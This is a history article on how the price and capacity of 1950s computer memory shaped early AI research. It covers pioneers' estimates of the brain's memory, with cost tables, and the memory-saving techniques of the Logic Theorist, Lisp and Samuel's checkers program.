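# Computer memory and early artificial intelligence: how the cost of hardware shaped research and forecasts

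## What was computer memory in the 1950s, and what did it cost?

Computer memory holds the program a computer is running and the numbers the program works on. In the 1950s, a typical machine's main memory held a few thousand numbers, and on a large machine it could cost more than the processor. The first artificial intelligence (AI) researchers had to fit their programs into memories of this size, and they made their forecasts about thinking machines when every extra digit of storage had a noticeable price.

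AI research, the attempt to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, is almost as old as the electronic computer. In February 1947 the British mathematician Alan Turing lectured in London on a machine he was designing, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). Jack Copeland, who published the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004), calls it the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The field got its name in 1955, when John McCarthy of Dartmouth College used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a workshop there the following summer. McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon attended, and over the next decade they founded the three leading American centres, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers there wrote programs to prove theorems, play games and answer questions in English. This work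 pushed the limits of computing, according to *Conjoined Twins*, a history of AI and computer science in *Communications of the ACM*, so it needed the biggest and most expensive computers available.

### Why a program takes up memory

The first electronic computers did not store their programs in memory. Operators set up Colossus, the British codebreaking machine of the Second World War, for a new task by changing its wiring with plugs and switches, and the American ENIAC worked in much the same way. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, coded as numbers, alongside the data.

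In a talk to the Royal Society in March 1948, Max Newman, the mathematician who started the computer project at Manchester University, described memory as a set of numbered "houses", each containing a row of, say, forty 0s and 1s. An instruction is also a row of this kind. In Newman's example, it splits into the numbers 11, 13, 27 and 4. The 4 means "add", so the machine adds the contents of houses 11 and 13, puts the sum in house 27, and goes on to the next instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* quotes the talk at length.

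A bit, short for binary digit, is a single 0 or 1, and a word is the fixed-length row of bits stored at one memory address. The ACE had words of 32 bits, and IBM's large scientific machines had words of 36. Turing measured storage in bits. By his definition, which still holds, a store has a capacity of *m* bits if it can hold any sequence of *m* 0s and 1s.

Instructions and data share the same memory, so a longer program leaves less room for data. Turing calculated that if instructions filled the ACE's entire memory and the machine ran each one only once, it would finish within sixteen seconds, even if every instruction took the longest possible time. Useful programs therefore had to repeat instructions in loops.

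Computer builders soon divided storage into two kinds. Main memory is fast, and the processor works from it directly. Bulk storage is slower and cheaper, and a program copies blocks of information from it into main memory shortly before using them.

### Quick access against a low price

Turing spent much of his 1947 lecture on memory, which he thought mattered more than speed if machines were ever to show intelligence. The cheap ways of storing numbers made them slow to retrieve. In the 1930s he had imagined a theoretical machine with an endless paper tape. He pointed out that on a real tape with three million entries, getting from one entry to the next one needed would mean passing a million others on average. He also considered a machine that fetched its numbers from books. Moving one 200-gram book ten metres every thousandth of a second would take about half of Britain's electricity.

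At the other extreme was the flip-flop, a circuit of two valves (vacuum tubes) in which current flows through one valve or the other. A pulse switches it from one state to the other, so the pair holds one bit, which the machine can read almost at once. Turing told his audience that storing an ordinary novel this way would cost many millions of pounds. A novel of half a million characters, at six bits each, would take three million bits and therefore six million valves. The later Colossus machines had about 2,400 valves each. In 1945, Turing estimated that building the entire ACE would cost £11,200.

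He needed something in between and chose the mercury delay line, an idea he credited to the American engineer Presper Eckert. A delay line stores bits as sound. A quartz crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns electrical pulses into pressure waves, with a pulse for 1 and a gap for 0. The waves travel down the tube, and a second crystal turns them back into electricity. A circuit then cleans up the pulses, times them against a clock and feeds them back into the tube, so the pattern can circulate for as long as needed. Turing's tubes were five feet long. Sound takes just over a thousandth of a second to travel that far in mercury, so with pulses a millionth of a second apart, each tube could hold 1,024 bits. Two hundred tubes would give the ACE about 200,000 bits.

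Delay lines were slow because a number could be read only when it came out of the end of the tube, which took half a millisecond on average. In that time the ACE could have added about fifteen pairs of numbers. Turing reduced the wait by scattering the instructions along the line so that each came out just when the machine was ready for it. This worked, though Copeland describes the programming as difficult and untidy. When engineers finally built the full-scale ACE, it had only a few dozen delay lines, supplemented by four magnetic drums.

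Turing expected a different device, the cathode-ray tube used as the screen in radar and television sets, to prevail in the end. Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn got it working as memory at Manchester. Their tube stored bits as spots of electric charge in a grid on its face. The electron beam could go straight to any spot, so the machine didn't have to wait for other bits to pass first. On 21 June 1948 their first small computer ran a program of seventeen instructions from such a tube. But the charge leaked away, so the machine had to keep rewriting it, and electrical noise could spoil the faint signals.

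These problems led the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that was building a computer called JOHNNIAC, to reject cathode-ray tubes and order a rival device, the Selectron, from the manufacturer RCA. The Selectron was a special valve that held 256 bits and gave signals a thousand times stronger than a cathode-ray tube's. In a memorandum of June 1953, reprinted in Gruenberger's *History of the JOHNNIAC*, the head of RAND's mathematics division complained that RCA's unit price rose with the size of the order and that nobody knew how long the tubes would last. RAND was considering starting with half the memory it had planned. "We can do a lot of computing with 256 words," he wrote, and if really pressed they could manage with 128. Each Selectron cost RCA $500 to make, according to a figure quoted in Thelen's *Johnniac*, or nearly two dollars a bit before any profit.

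### Drums, tapes and cores

The usual bulk store of the early 1950s was the magnetic drum, a metal cylinder that spun under a row of heads. The heads wrote bits as magnetised spots on its surface and read them back. Manchester added a drum to its computer in 1949. A drum held a lot of data and kept it for a long time, but the processor had to wait for the right spot to reach a head.

Core memory removed the wait for stored data. Jay Forrester began work on it at MIT in 1949, and it soon replaced the other kinds of main memory after IBM announced the 704 and 705 computers with core in 1954. A core is a small ring of magnetic ceramic, about two millimetres across in 1960. A pulse of current through the hole magnetises the ring clockwise or anticlockwise, and the ring stays magnetised after the current stops. One direction represents 1 and the other represents 0.

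*Computer Memory Devices* (Electronics World, 1960) describes how a machine picks out one ring among thousands without giving each its own switch. The rings sit where the wires of a grid cross, often 64 wires by 64. To write a 1, the machine sends half of the necessary current through one vertical wire and half through one horizontal wire. Half the current can't flip a ring, so only the ring where the two wires cross can change. To read, the machine sends the half-currents the other way, which pushes the ring to 0. If the ring held a 1, its flip produces a few thousandths of a volt in another wire that runs through all the rings. If it held a 0, there is no signal. Reading therefore erases a 1, and the machine has to write it back immediately. Each grid supplies one bit of every word, so a computer with 36-bit words needs a stack of 36 grids, which it reads all at once.

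Every bit needed its own ring, and every ring needed several wires through it. The largest memory of an IBM 704 had 1,179,648 rings. At first workers threaded the wires by hand, and a 64-by-64 grid took 25 hours. Machinery later cut that to twelve minutes, according to *Core memory*, a page from the University of Amsterdam's computer museum. *A look at IBM S/360 core memory* (2019) gives the weight of 128 kilobytes of core memory in the 1960s as 610 pounds.

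On the IBM 704, memory with faster access cost more per bit. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL) surveyed the computers then in use, and BRL's *IBM 704 Data Processing System* (1961) gives an access time of 12 microseconds for core and 12,000 for the drum. IBM's list price was $1,040,000 for a core memory of 32,768 words, or about 88 cents a bit, and $167,400 for a drum of 8,192 words, or 57 cents a bit. The drum was a poor bargain because it was a thousand times slower but only about a third cheaper per bit, and many owners of the large core memory had no drum. One site with the 704's successor, the 709, removed its drum after six months, according to BRL's *IBM 709 Data Processing System*.

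Tape was the cheap medium. A drive cost $29,800 and a reel held about 900,000 words, so storage cost less than a tenth of a cent a bit, not counting the control unit that the drives shared. But the drive moved tape at 75 inches a second, so running through a full reel took more than six minutes. Turing's novel would have filled less than a tenth of a reel. Storing it in core at the 704's price would have cost about $2.6 million.

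### What the machines held

Christopher Strachey's draughts (checkers) player, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as the first working AI program, ran on the commercial version of the Manchester machine. Newell and Simon used JOHNNIAC in their work with the programmer Cliff Shaw. From the late 1960s, the usual computer in American AI laboratories was Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10.

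| Machine | Year | Memory in words | Memory in bits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, as Turing described it | 1947 | 6,400 of 32 bits | 204,800 | £11,200 (estimate of 1945) |
| Manchester Mark 1 | 1950 | about 4,100 of 40 bits, mostly on a drum | about 165,000 | – |
| JOHNNIAC, with Selectrons | 1953–54 | 256 of 40 bits | 10,240 | $470,000 |
| JOHNNIAC, with core | 1955 | 4,096 of 40 bits | 163,840 | – |
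| IBM 704 | announced 1954 | 4,096 to 32,768 of 36 bits | 147,456 to 1,179,648 | $1,994,000 and up, or $44,000 a month and up |
| PDP-10 | late 1960s | up to 262,144 of 36 bits | up to 9,437,184 | – |

The Manchester total comes from Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. JOHNNIAC's price comes from the Computer History Museum's catalogue entry *JOHNNIAC CPU*, which also lists the machine's initial memory as 1,024 words. The accounts from RAND all give 256; 1,024 was the planned size for the Princeton computer on which JOHNNIAC was modeled. For the PDP-10, the table shows the most memory that its 18-bit addresses allowed, but a laboratory could own much less.

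The largest core memory unit for the 704 cost $523,800, which was twice the price of the processor and about half the price of a typical system. Many sites in the BRL survey had only 8,192 words of memory. Most customers rented, at $20,000 a month for the full 32,768 words.

### The price of a bit in 1960

Core memory is commonly said to have cost 20 cents a bit in 1960. A megabyte is 1,048,576 eight-bit bytes, or 8,388,608 bits, so at that price it would have cost about $1.7 million. This figure is only an illustration, because the largest memory available on an IBM 704 was about a seventh of a megabyte.

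The figure of 20 cents a bit is less certain than the arithmetic. The University of Amsterdam page gives it without a citation, along with a subsequent price fall of 19 per cent a year, which would bring it under 4 cents by 1968. But the same page lists a core module from about that date, with 4,096 twelve-bit words for a Control Data computer, at 40,000 guilders, or about 22 cents a bit at the exchange rate of the time. IBM's list prices in the BRL survey are also far higher than 20 cents, at 88 cents a bit for the 704 and 80 cents for the 709, and the Computer History Museum puts early cores at about a dollar a bit.

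Part of the gap may come from what each price covers. IBM's prices included the cabinet, the electronics and IBM's profit, and the 704 was an old design by 1960. Cheaper core was available in 1961, when Control Data was offering the 160-A, a desk-sized computer with 8,192 words of twelve bits, for $90,000. The whole machine, including the processor, cost 92 cents per bit of memory, so the memory alone must have cost a good deal less. Twenty cents a bit may be a fair guess at what core cost to manufacture, but it is low for what a customer paid. At IBM's prices, a megabyte would have cost between $6.7 million and $7.4 million.

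## How much memory did the pioneers think a thinking machine would need?

The pioneers' estimates ranged from a few million bits to about 3 × 10²⁰ bits, partly because they were counting different things. Alan Turing asked how much memory a program would need to play chess or hold a conversation. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician John von Neumann estimated how much the brain's cells could switch, receive or store.

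### Turing's estimates

In his 1947 lecture, Turing said that the ACE's 200,000 bits were "probably comparable with the memory capacity of a minnow", though he gave no calculation for the comparison. He ranked memory above speed because a machine with too little memory could do only trivial jobs, while a slow machine would take longer, which mattered commercially.

This view grew out of Turing's work on the theoretical machine with the endless tape. He had proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can imitate any of the others. It reads a description of the other machine from its tape and looks up what to do at each step. A more complicated machine needs a longer description, but the universal machine stays the same. Electronic computers were practical versions of it, with memory in place of the tape. So if the brain was a kind of machine, a computer with enough memory could imitate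 it without more complicated circuits.

In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that memory capacity "more than anything else determines the complexity of its possible behaviour". He listed capacities of 90 bits for a desk calculator, 1,100 for the Manchester computer that July, and 60,000 for the ACE as then proposed. The ACE figure was less than a third of the one in his lecture.

Turing also wanted machines that could learn by altering their own instructions, and he thought experiments could begin once someone provided a reasonably large memory. He put the capacity of the human brain at about 10¹⁰ bits, or ten billion. He didn't explain the figure, but it matches the usual estimate at the time for the number of nerve cells in the brain, so he may have allowed one bit per cell. He thought most of this capacity went on visual impressions and other "comparatively wasteful" uses. He therefore hoped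 to make real progress with a few million bits, especially in a limited field such as chess. Three million bits would be fifteen times the memory of the ACE and would hold the novel in his example.

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* set a harder task, the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's capacity then ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing favoured the lower values and believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game took more than 10⁹ bits (a billion), at least against a blind man, and he expected computers of that size to play it well by about the end of the century. He gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10⁹ bits, so his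 limit for the game was half an encyclopaedia, or about 330 novels.

Turing's figure of 10⁹ bits was a judgement. He took the lowest estimate for the brain and cut it by a factor of ten, on the grounds that most of the brain's memory held pictures, though he had no measurement of how much did. He took the figure seriously enough to work out how long that much program would take to write. He could produce about a thousand bits a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job if they threw nothing away. Working every day of the year, they would produce about 1.1 billion bits (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50). He wanted a quicker method and suggested programming a simple "child" machine, which would still need the full memory but would fill it by being taught.

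Turing called 10⁷ bits "a very practicable possibility even by present techniques". The Manchester machine held a sixtieth as much, most of it on a slow drum. If he meant memory with quick access, he was too optimistic. Even in the late 1960s, a PDP-10 with the most memory it could address held slightly less than 10⁷ bits. He saw no need for faster machines, because the parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

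### A hundred Manchester computers

In a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that existing computers might well be fast enough to imitate a brain but probably lacked the memory. He thought it would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer", or one of the same size if engineers found a better way of storing information.

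In his 1951 radio talk, Turing said that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. By his own 1950 figure, that computer held about 165,000 bits. A hundred times that is 16.5 million, about a sixtieth of the 10⁹ he had allowed for the imitation game. He may have had a larger machine in mind. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) notes that the Ferranti Mark 1 had replaced the earlier Manchester computer that February. In another talk in the same series, Freddie Williams, the engineer behind Manchester's cathode-ray memory, said a computer had to find room for about half a million 0s and 1s. A hundred times that is 50 million, still only a twentieth of 10⁹. Turing's talk and paper don't contradict each other, because he said "at least", and he may simply have wanted a round number for the radio.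 Even so, his minimum for imitating a brain was strikingly close to the 10⁷ bits he already considered practicable.

Turing compared the programmer to someone trying to write a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, without enough paper and without knowing what to write. Paper stood for memory, and running short of it "could only be a technical or financial problem". Not knowing what to write was more fundamental. In 1947 Turing had called storage the key to the problem of the digital computer, but by 1950 he thought the problem was mainly one of programming and expected the engineering to keep up.

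### Niagara Falls

McCulloch was less hopeful about the engineering. In 1949 he told a meeting of electrical engineers in New York that the brain was a digital machine with about ten billion relays, or switches, each of which either sends a pulse or doesn't. He said a computer with that many valves would not fit in a large building, and would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it. ENIAC, with its ten thousand or so valves, had no more relays than a flatworm, he said. Nerve cells were also cheap, at a hundredth of a cent each if a human being cost a million dollars to produce.

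Time magazine reported the Niagara comparison with ten million valves instead of ten billion. Von Neumann later put the power consumption of a valve at 5 to 10 watts. At that rate, ten million valves would use 50 to 100 megawatts and ten billion would use 50 to 100 gigawatts. The power stations at Niagara today can generate a few gigawatts, which is far more than the magazine's machine would need and far less than McCulloch's would. He also misstated the brain's power as 2.4 watts. The heat output he started from, a quarter of a kilocalorie a minute, comes to about 17 watts. By either figure, the brain uses far less power than a valve machine would.

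McCulloch also estimated the capacity of one kind of human memory. He thought it works like a file of snapshots, taken up to ten times a second, which would make about 10¹⁰ in a lifetime. He guessed that each snapshot held fewer than a thousand marks or blanks, so the whole file came to at most 10¹³ bits. That was more than the number of connections he thought there were between nerve cells, so he concluded that the brain must store each bit in something about the size of a protein molecule. He cited the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who had calculated in 1948 that experience leaves traces in some 10²¹ protein molecules.

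McCulloch's reason for looking beyond the connections no longer holds. By current estimates, the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Storing one bit at each would provide ten times the capacity his snapshots need.

### Von Neumann's comparison of parts

Von Neumann had helped design the stored-program computer. In *The Computer & the Brain*, a short book published after his death, von Neumann (1958) compared nerve cells with valves and with transistors, the small solid switches that were starting to replace valves.

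The valves and transistors in large computers were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as nerve cells. A nerve cell needs about a hundredth of a second to recover fully after sending a pulse, while a valve or transistor was ready again in a millionth of a second or less.

The nerve cell had a far larger lead in size and power. The brain fits about 10¹⁰ cells into a litre, or a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre per cell, while the transistors of the time took up 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each when packed together. The brain runs on about 10 watts, or a billionth of a watt per cell, while a transistor used about a tenth of a watt. Von Neumann estimated the nerve cell's advantage at a factor of 10⁸ to 10⁹ in both size and power. After accounting for the difference in speed, he found that nerve cells could perform about 10,000 times as many operations in a given time as artificial parts of the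 same total size.

His figures support McCulloch's claim that the machine would need a large building, even if it were made of transistors. Ten billion transistors at 10 to 100 cubic centimetres each would fill a cube 46 to 100 metres high and use a gigawatt.

But a computer doesn't have to match the brain part for part. Von Neumann expected the brain, with its many slow cells, to do many things at once, and a computer, with fewer and faster parts, to do them one after another. Faster parts can therefore make up for having fewer of them, but only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. A machine that works step by step also has to store its intermediate results until it needs them, so von Neumann thought computers were likely to need more memory than brains for the same work.

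### A lifetime without forgetting

Von Neumann estimated the brain's memory capacity separately. He admitted that nobody knew where the memory was or what it consisted of, and compared this ignorance to that of the Greeks who placed the mind in the diaphragm. He therefore calculated how much information the brain receives and assumed that it retains all of it.

He began with receptors, the nerve cells that respond to light, sound, pressure and the like. A standard receptor seemed to take in about 14 distinct impressions a second, and he counted each as one bit. He then treated all 10¹⁰ nerve cells as receptors, on the grounds that each of them responds to something inside or outside the body. A life of sixty years lasts about 2 × 10⁹ seconds. Multiplying these together gives his total:

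10¹⁰ cells × 14 bits a second × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

The last assumption was that there is "no true forgetting in the nervous system", meaning that impressions may leave the centre of attention but the brain never erases them. Von Neumann said there was some evidence for this but did not describe it.

The multiplication is correct, but each assumption makes the estimate higher. Most nerve cells get their signals from other nerve cells, so counting every cell as a receptor counts the same information each time it is passed on. Treating each impression as a separate bit ignores repetition, such as the nearly constant picture a person receives while looking at a wall for a minute. The total also includes all the time a person spends asleep.

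Von Neumann's own figures for computers also give a reason to doubt his estimate of the brain's memory. He thought the brain's advantage over a computer in memory was not unreasonably larger than its advantage in active parts. A typical computer of the time had about 10⁴ active parts and 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits of memory. The brain, with 10¹⁰ cells, had a million times as many parts, but his estimate gave it at least a hundred trillion times as much memory. He noted elsewhere in the book that counting synapses instead of cells might raise the number of parts by a factor of 10 to 100, but that would explain little of the difference. If the brain had 10 to 100 bits of memory per active part, as those computers did, it would hold only 10¹¹ to 10¹² bits.

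### What people retain

In 1986 Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, published an estimate based on how much people remember when tested, rather than on guesses about cells. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes the method. Landauer collected experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Often a second group took the test without having seen the material, to show how many answers people could get right by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the groups' scores into bits and divided by the time the first group had spent on the material.

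Landauer found that people retained close to two bits a second, whether they were memorising pictures, words or music. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than 10⁹ bits. He and von Neumann assumed lifetimes of similar length, so their totals differ almost entirely because Landauer used a rate of two bits a second for the whole person, while von Neumann used 14 bits a second for each cell.

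Merkle notes that Landauer's estimate is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Landauer measured what people could recall or recognise, which excludes skills such as riding a bicycle and the working memory that holds a current thought. The brain may also use many more bits to store what people remember than he measured. Still, his result is good evidence against von Neumann's assumption that people never lose any memories. It is also close to the 10⁹ bits that Turing guessed a program would need for the imitation game, though Landauer was measuring how much people learn.

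Neuroscientists now usually estimate the brain's memory from its synapses. Synapses vary in strength, and the more strengths the brain can tell apart, the more bits each synapse can hold. Strength correlates with size, which researchers can measure under an electron microscope. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for places in rat brain tissue where one nerve fibre made two contacts with the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in such a pair have been exposed to the same signals from both cells, so any difference in their size indicates how imprecisely the brain sets it. The smaller the difference, the more distinct sizes are possible. A later study, *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per synapse and cites earlier results of 2.7 to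 4.7.

According to the review *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Zheng and Meister multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by about 5 bits to get an upper limit of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits on the brain's memory. To reach von Neumann's total, each synapse would have to hold nearly three million bits. Zheng and Meister also note that the light-sensitive cones of one eye produce about 1.6 × 10⁹ bits a second, while people speak, read, type or memorise digits at only about ten bits a second. Storing ten bits a second for sixty years would take 2 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is close to Turing's 1947 figure.

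The synapse count is a limit on what the brain could store. Merkle objects that the brain is highly redundant, and that having many synapses doesn't prove that they all add to its memory. *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity*, another recent review, says that nobody knows the brain's capacity and quotes estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ bits, while *Artificial Stupidity* still treats Turing's range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ as the accepted one. The synapse count is the relevant figure for copying a brain. A machine that only has to know and say what a person does might manage with something nearer Landauer's figure, plus whatever memory its skills require.

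### From millions of bits to 10²⁰

The table sets the main estimates beside what the memory would have cost as core for an IBM 704, at 88 cents a bit.

| Estimate | What it measures | Bits | Cost in IBM 704 core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1947 | progress in a limited field such as chess | a few million | $2.6 million for 3 million bits |
| Turing, 1951 | imitating a brain, as a minimum | 1.65 × 10⁷ (or 5 × 10⁷) | $15 million (or $44 million) |
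| Turing, 1950 | playing the imitation game | at most 10⁹ | $880 million |
| Landauer, 1986 | what a person retains in a lifetime | just over 10⁹ | about $1 billion |
| Turing, 1947 | capacity of the brain | 10¹⁰ | $8.8 billion |
| McCulloch, 1949 | a lifetime of mental snapshots | 10¹³ | $8.8 trillion |
| Zheng and Meister | upper limit from synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | $440 trillion |
| von Neumann, 1958 | everything the nerve cells take in over a lifetime | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | $250 million trillion |

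The highest estimate of human memory, von Neumann's, is more than a hundred billion times the lowest, Landauer's.

The high estimates encouraged the view that engineers could not match the brain with any parts they knew how to make. McCulloch said that "engineers cannot hope to compete with nature" until they could print the parts of a valve on plastic, with films one molecule thick between them. His memory estimate supported this view, since it required storing each bit in something the size of a molecule. Von Neumann made no such forecast from his own, much larger figure of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, but engineers would have had no hope of reaching it. Even on magnetic tape, the cheapest medium of the 1950s, that many bits would have filled more than eight trillion of the IBM 704's reels, while Turing's 10⁹ bits would have fitted on 31.

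## How did programmers fit reasoning and learning into a few thousand words of memory?

The first programs that reasoned or learned ran in far less memory than the few million bits Turing had wanted for chess. JOHNNIAC's core memory held 163,840 bits. Programmers allocated memory for all of a program's data from one shared pool, reused words as they became free, and moved whatever they could to drums and tapes.

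### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist proved theorems in symbolic logic, the algebra of statements joined by words such as "or", "not" and "implies". Newell and Simon designed it, and Shaw had to fit it into JOHNNIAC's tiny memory, as Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* recounts. Many people regard the Logic Theorist as the first successful AI program, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), although Strachey's draughts player ran earlier.

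The Logic Theorist's creators gave it the first 52 theorems of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It proved 38 of them and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. In most of the 14 failures, the program reached its limit on time or memory. Its creators knew that one of the 14 was impossible for it to prove.

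The program worked backwards from the theorem. To prove a formula B, it might search the theorems it already had for one of the form "A implies B". If it found one, it only had to prove A, so it added A to a list of subproblems and repeated the process.

The Logic Theorist wrote new formulas as it ran, and their number and length depended on how the search went, so nobody could say in advance how much memory they would take. In most other programs of the time, the programmer fixed the set of variables beforehand and the machine only worked out their values.

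Researchers at IBM ran into the same difficulty with a program that proved theorems in school geometry on an IBM 704. Reserving a block of memory for each list, large enough for the longest it was likely to get, would not work. Gelernter, Hansen and Gerberich explain in *A Fortran-Compiled List-Processing Language* that the blocks would quickly use up the fast memory, and that the program could still fail when one list outgrew its block while most of the memory was almost empty. For example, reserving 300 words for each of a hundred lists would take 30,000 of the 32,768 words on the largest 704, even if most of the lists never held more than ten items.

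### Linked lists

Newell, Shaw and Simon solved the problem with list processing, which they built into a series of programming languages called Information Processing Languages, or IPL. The items of an IPL list could be stored anywhere in memory, linked by a second set of words called location words. A JOHNNIAC word had room for two addresses, so each location word held the address of an item in one half and the address of the next location word in the other.

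Suppose a list contains three items, A, B and C, stored at addresses 300, 512 and 77. The list starts with the location word at address 100, which holds 300, the address of A, and 2040, the address of the next location word. Word 2040 holds 512, the address of B, and 861, where the list continues. Word 861 holds 77, the address of C, and a negative number that marks the end of the list.

To delete B, the program only has to replace the 2040 in word 100 with 861, so that the list goes directly from A to C. Adding an item is nearly as easy, and nothing already on the list has to move.

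After the deletion, words 2040 and 512 are free, but they are scattered among words still in use. IPL kept track of free words by linking them into a list called the available-space list. When the program needed a word, it took the first one on this list, and when it deleted something, it put the freed words back at the front. Since every list drew on the same supply, no list had its own size limit.

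The links took up a lot of memory. The three items fill three words and their location words fill three more, so the list takes 240 bits to hold 120 bits of data. Location words took up about half of the Logic Theorist's list memory. Linked lists were also slow to search. In an ordinary block, the machine can find the fiftieth item by adding 49 to the address of the first, but in a linked list it has to follow 49 links. Newell and Shaw thought the slowness might be the more serious problem.

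The program left little room for lists. It consisted of about 1,600 words of IPL instructions, 1,600 words of machine code and 400 words of directories and constants, so fewer than 500 of JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words remained. A short formula such as "p implies (not-q or p)" took five items, one for each variable and connective, or ten words with the links. About fifty formulas of this length would have filled the remaining space.

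Newell and Shaw therefore moved almost all the higher-level routines to JOHNNIAC's drum, which held 9,216 words. When the program needed one of these routines, it copied the routine into a reserved section of core and later overwrote it with another. The data stayed in core because a program that follows links all over memory would have constantly had to wait for the drum.

Building large routines out of smaller ones saved even more space. Written out in full, the Logic Theorist would have needed about 8,000 basic instructions of two words each, or 16,000 words, which was more than the core and drum could hold together.

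The program also tracked its memory use. While it had space, it stored results that it might need again, to reduce computing overall. When space ran short, it recomputed them each time. Similarly, if the geometry program ran out of free words, it could erase notes such as which lines in a diagram were equal, and recompute them later.

Shortage of memory was only one reason for using lists. Newell and Shaw wanted to create lists, and lists of lists, without planning them in advance, so they accepted a language that they knew used a great deal of memory and time. The National Research Council stresses that AI researchers needed to represent formulas, proofs and plans, and that lists gave them a simple and universal way to do it. Programmers would probably have wanted lists even with unlimited memory, when they could have reserved enormous blocks and wasted most of the space.

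Gelernter and colleagues thought that storing data in lists wasted less memory than the half it appeared to waste. In their version of list processing for the IBM 704, an item of 15 bits or fewer went directly into the location word and needed no word of its own. Several lists could also share one item. The entry for a line segment, for instance, pointed to the entries for its two end points instead of repeating their coordinates. As a program built more lists that shared more items, the memory came closer to holding one word of useful information in every word of storage.

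They were less convincing about speed. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved the same theorems as the Logic Theorist between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as fast. They largely blamed this gap on the fact that JOHNNIAC had to interpret each IPL instruction as it ran. But they estimated that their own language, which avoided interpretation, would run only about five times as fast as an interpreted one, so other causes must account for a factor of at least 200. Wang had a faster computer and, more importantly, a better method, a mechanical procedure that settles any formula of this kind without searching earlier theorems for a proof.

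### Lisp and garbage collection

Sharing items between lists made it harder to know when a word was free. If a program erased a list along with its items, any other list that shared one of those items would be left pointing to a word that might soon hold something else. Gelernter and colleagues let one list own each item and the others borrow it. A mark in each location word recorded whether the list owned or borrowed the item, and the item had to stay in memory until no list was borrowing it.

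John McCarthy, a consultant to the geometry project, had suggested writing its list processing in FORTRAN, IBM's language for numerical work. He later designed Lisp, a language based on lists, at MIT. Programmers using Lisp did not have to free memory themselves.

A Lisp cell on the IBM 704 was a 36-bit word that held two 15-bit addresses, usually one for an item and one for the next cell. McCarthy wrote in his 1960 paper on Lisp that a run started with about 15,000 free cells, a little under half the words in the largest 704. A program took cells from the free list as it needed them and did not have to return any. When the list was empty, the program paused while a routine called the garbage collector ran.

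The garbage collector started from a few fixed locations that held the addresses of everything the program was working on. From each, it followed the links from cell to cell and marked every cell it reached by changing the sign bit, one of the six bits in the cell not used by its two addresses. It stopped following a path when it reached a cell that was already marked, so it never followed a shared list twice or went round a circular one forever.

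The collector then went through the area set aside for lists, cell by cell. If a cell had no mark, no chain of links led to it, and the program could never use it again. The collector joined the unmarked cells into a new free list, removed the marks from the others and let the program continue.

In the three-item list above, deleting B cuts the only link to word 2040. A garbage collector would go from word 100 to word 861 without reaching 2040, so it would put 2040 back on the free list. If another list also contained B, the collector would reach word 512 through that list and not free it, so neither list would need to own B.

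Each garbage collection took several seconds on the 704. McCarthy pointed out that it had to recover at least several thousand cells each time, or the program would spend most of its time collecting. The method therefore worked badly when data the program still needed filled nearly all the memory. Later versions of Lisp could collect garbage in the background, as Krakauer recalls in *Moby Memory* (2011), a memoir of MIT's AI laboratory.

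Garbage collection has remained in use long after the memory shortage of the 1950s. Lisp could not work well without some form of automatic memory management, and the National Research Council traces its influence on later languages such as Smalltalk and Java. McCarthy recommended garbage collection partly because it was more convenient for programmers than keeping track of unwanted lists themselves, which was still true when memory became cheap.

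### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM needed memory to store what his checkers program learned from experience. The program ran on an IBM 704, and he compared two ways for it to improve in a 1959 paper in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*.

A computer can't play checkers by following every line of play to the end, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each move (a combinatorial explosion). Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move. His program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, and chose the move that led to the best score it could get if its opponent also played well.

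In the first method, rote learning, the program saved positions from its games with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. If one of these positions came up at the end of a later search, the program used the saved score instead of calculating one with the formula. When a three-move search ended at a position whose saved score also came from looking three moves ahead, the program got the benefit of looking six moves ahead.

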